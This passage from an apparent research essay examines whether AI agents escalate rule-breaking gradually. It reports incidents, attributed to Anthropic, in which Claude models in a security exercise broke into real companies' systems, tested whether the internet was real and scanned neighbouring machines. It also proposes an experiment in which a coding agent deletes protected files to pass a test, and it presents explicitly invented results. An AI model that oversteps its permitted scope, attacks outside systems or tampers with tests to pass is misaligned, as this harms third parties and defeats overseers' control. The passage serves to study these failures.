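| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
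| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of a clear instruction. Distance from the instruction could also explain part of this, since models may give more weight to whatever they read last. Arike's experiment with filler text is some evidence against this explanation, but it used older models and a much longer gap. Inserting three turns of harmless work after the reminder would help separate the two explanations.

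In another incident, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked on that assumption and almost never questioned it, so there was no visible gradual escalation. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to end its task. Anthropic has not analyzed that incident in the same depth.

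An internal research model came closest to escalating step by step. It stayed within the exercise for more than 470 actions, until its target shut down automatically. It then searched for the missing target, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Next, it scanned neighboring systems, concluded that they belonged to other contestants and broke into them. It stopped at action 1,238, when it recognized a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs.

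The researchers also tried giving this model explicit permission to abandon the task if the environment had failed. From the point where it had just found its target missing, it always quit within four turns. From the later point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. This is consistent with each step making it harder to turn back, but by then the model also had a new theory about where the target might be, which gave it another reason to continue.

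All four cases have the weakness of corporate scandals, because Anthropic found them by searching an enormous number of transcripts for serious breaches.

### An experiment that could show escalation

To demonstrate escalation, a study would need to show that agents become more likely to violate constraints from step to step within the same kind of task, and that their violations become more severe on a scale fixed in advance. To test whether the small steps cause the large violation, researchers would also need to compare agents that reach a temptation gradually with agents that face the same temptation abruptly.

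Researchers can copy an agent's whole situation just before the final temptation, which they can't do with a human participant. They can then keep the agent's earlier violations in the record of one copy, remove them from another, and run the last step hundreds of times with each.

For example, a coding agent could make ten small repairs after being told to leave certain files alone. In the gradual condition, it would get chances to read a protected file, then change a comment in one, then change a setting. In the abrupt condition, it would make the same repairs without those chances. Finally, agents in both conditions would face a test they could easily pass by deleting a protected file. The researchers would run this last step in three versions.

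| Version | Invented result A | Invented result B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, violations kept in the record | 30% delete the file | 30% |
| Gradual, violations replaced by permitted actions | 20% | 30% |
| Abrupt | 20% | 20% |

Both results would support the path claim, because the gradual condition leads to more deletions. In result A, the difference disappears when the violations are removed, so the agent's own record of wrongdoing must have caused it. In result B, the difference stays the same, so the cause must be something else about the gradual condition, such as having seen more protected files.

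As in experiments on people, the researchers would have to count every agent assigned to each condition. They would also have to undo any file changes from the early violations, or the agents in the second version would find damage whose cause was missing from their record.

Two more versions would help identify the mechanism. In one, the record would contain the same number of violations, but they would all be equally small instead of growing. If deletions were just as common, precedent would be enough to explain them, without a shifting reference point. In the other, researchers would write the small violations into the records of agents that had not chosen them, much as Martens and colleagues assigned people to kill more or fewer bugs.

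The researchers would need about 290 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 30 percent. Repeating a few tasks many times would not be enough, because Cao's results show that an agent tends to respond to the same task in the same way.

None of these studies included that experiment. Arike and colleagues and *Inherited Goal Drift* came closest to editing the record, but they swapped whole histories between models and didn't use a series of growing temptations. Anthropic edited real transcripts but didn't compare gradual and abrupt routes to the same act. Cao and colleagues offered agents several temptations in each task but didn't control which violations came first. Their tasks could supply much of the material for it if someone ranked the temptations by severity and varied their order.
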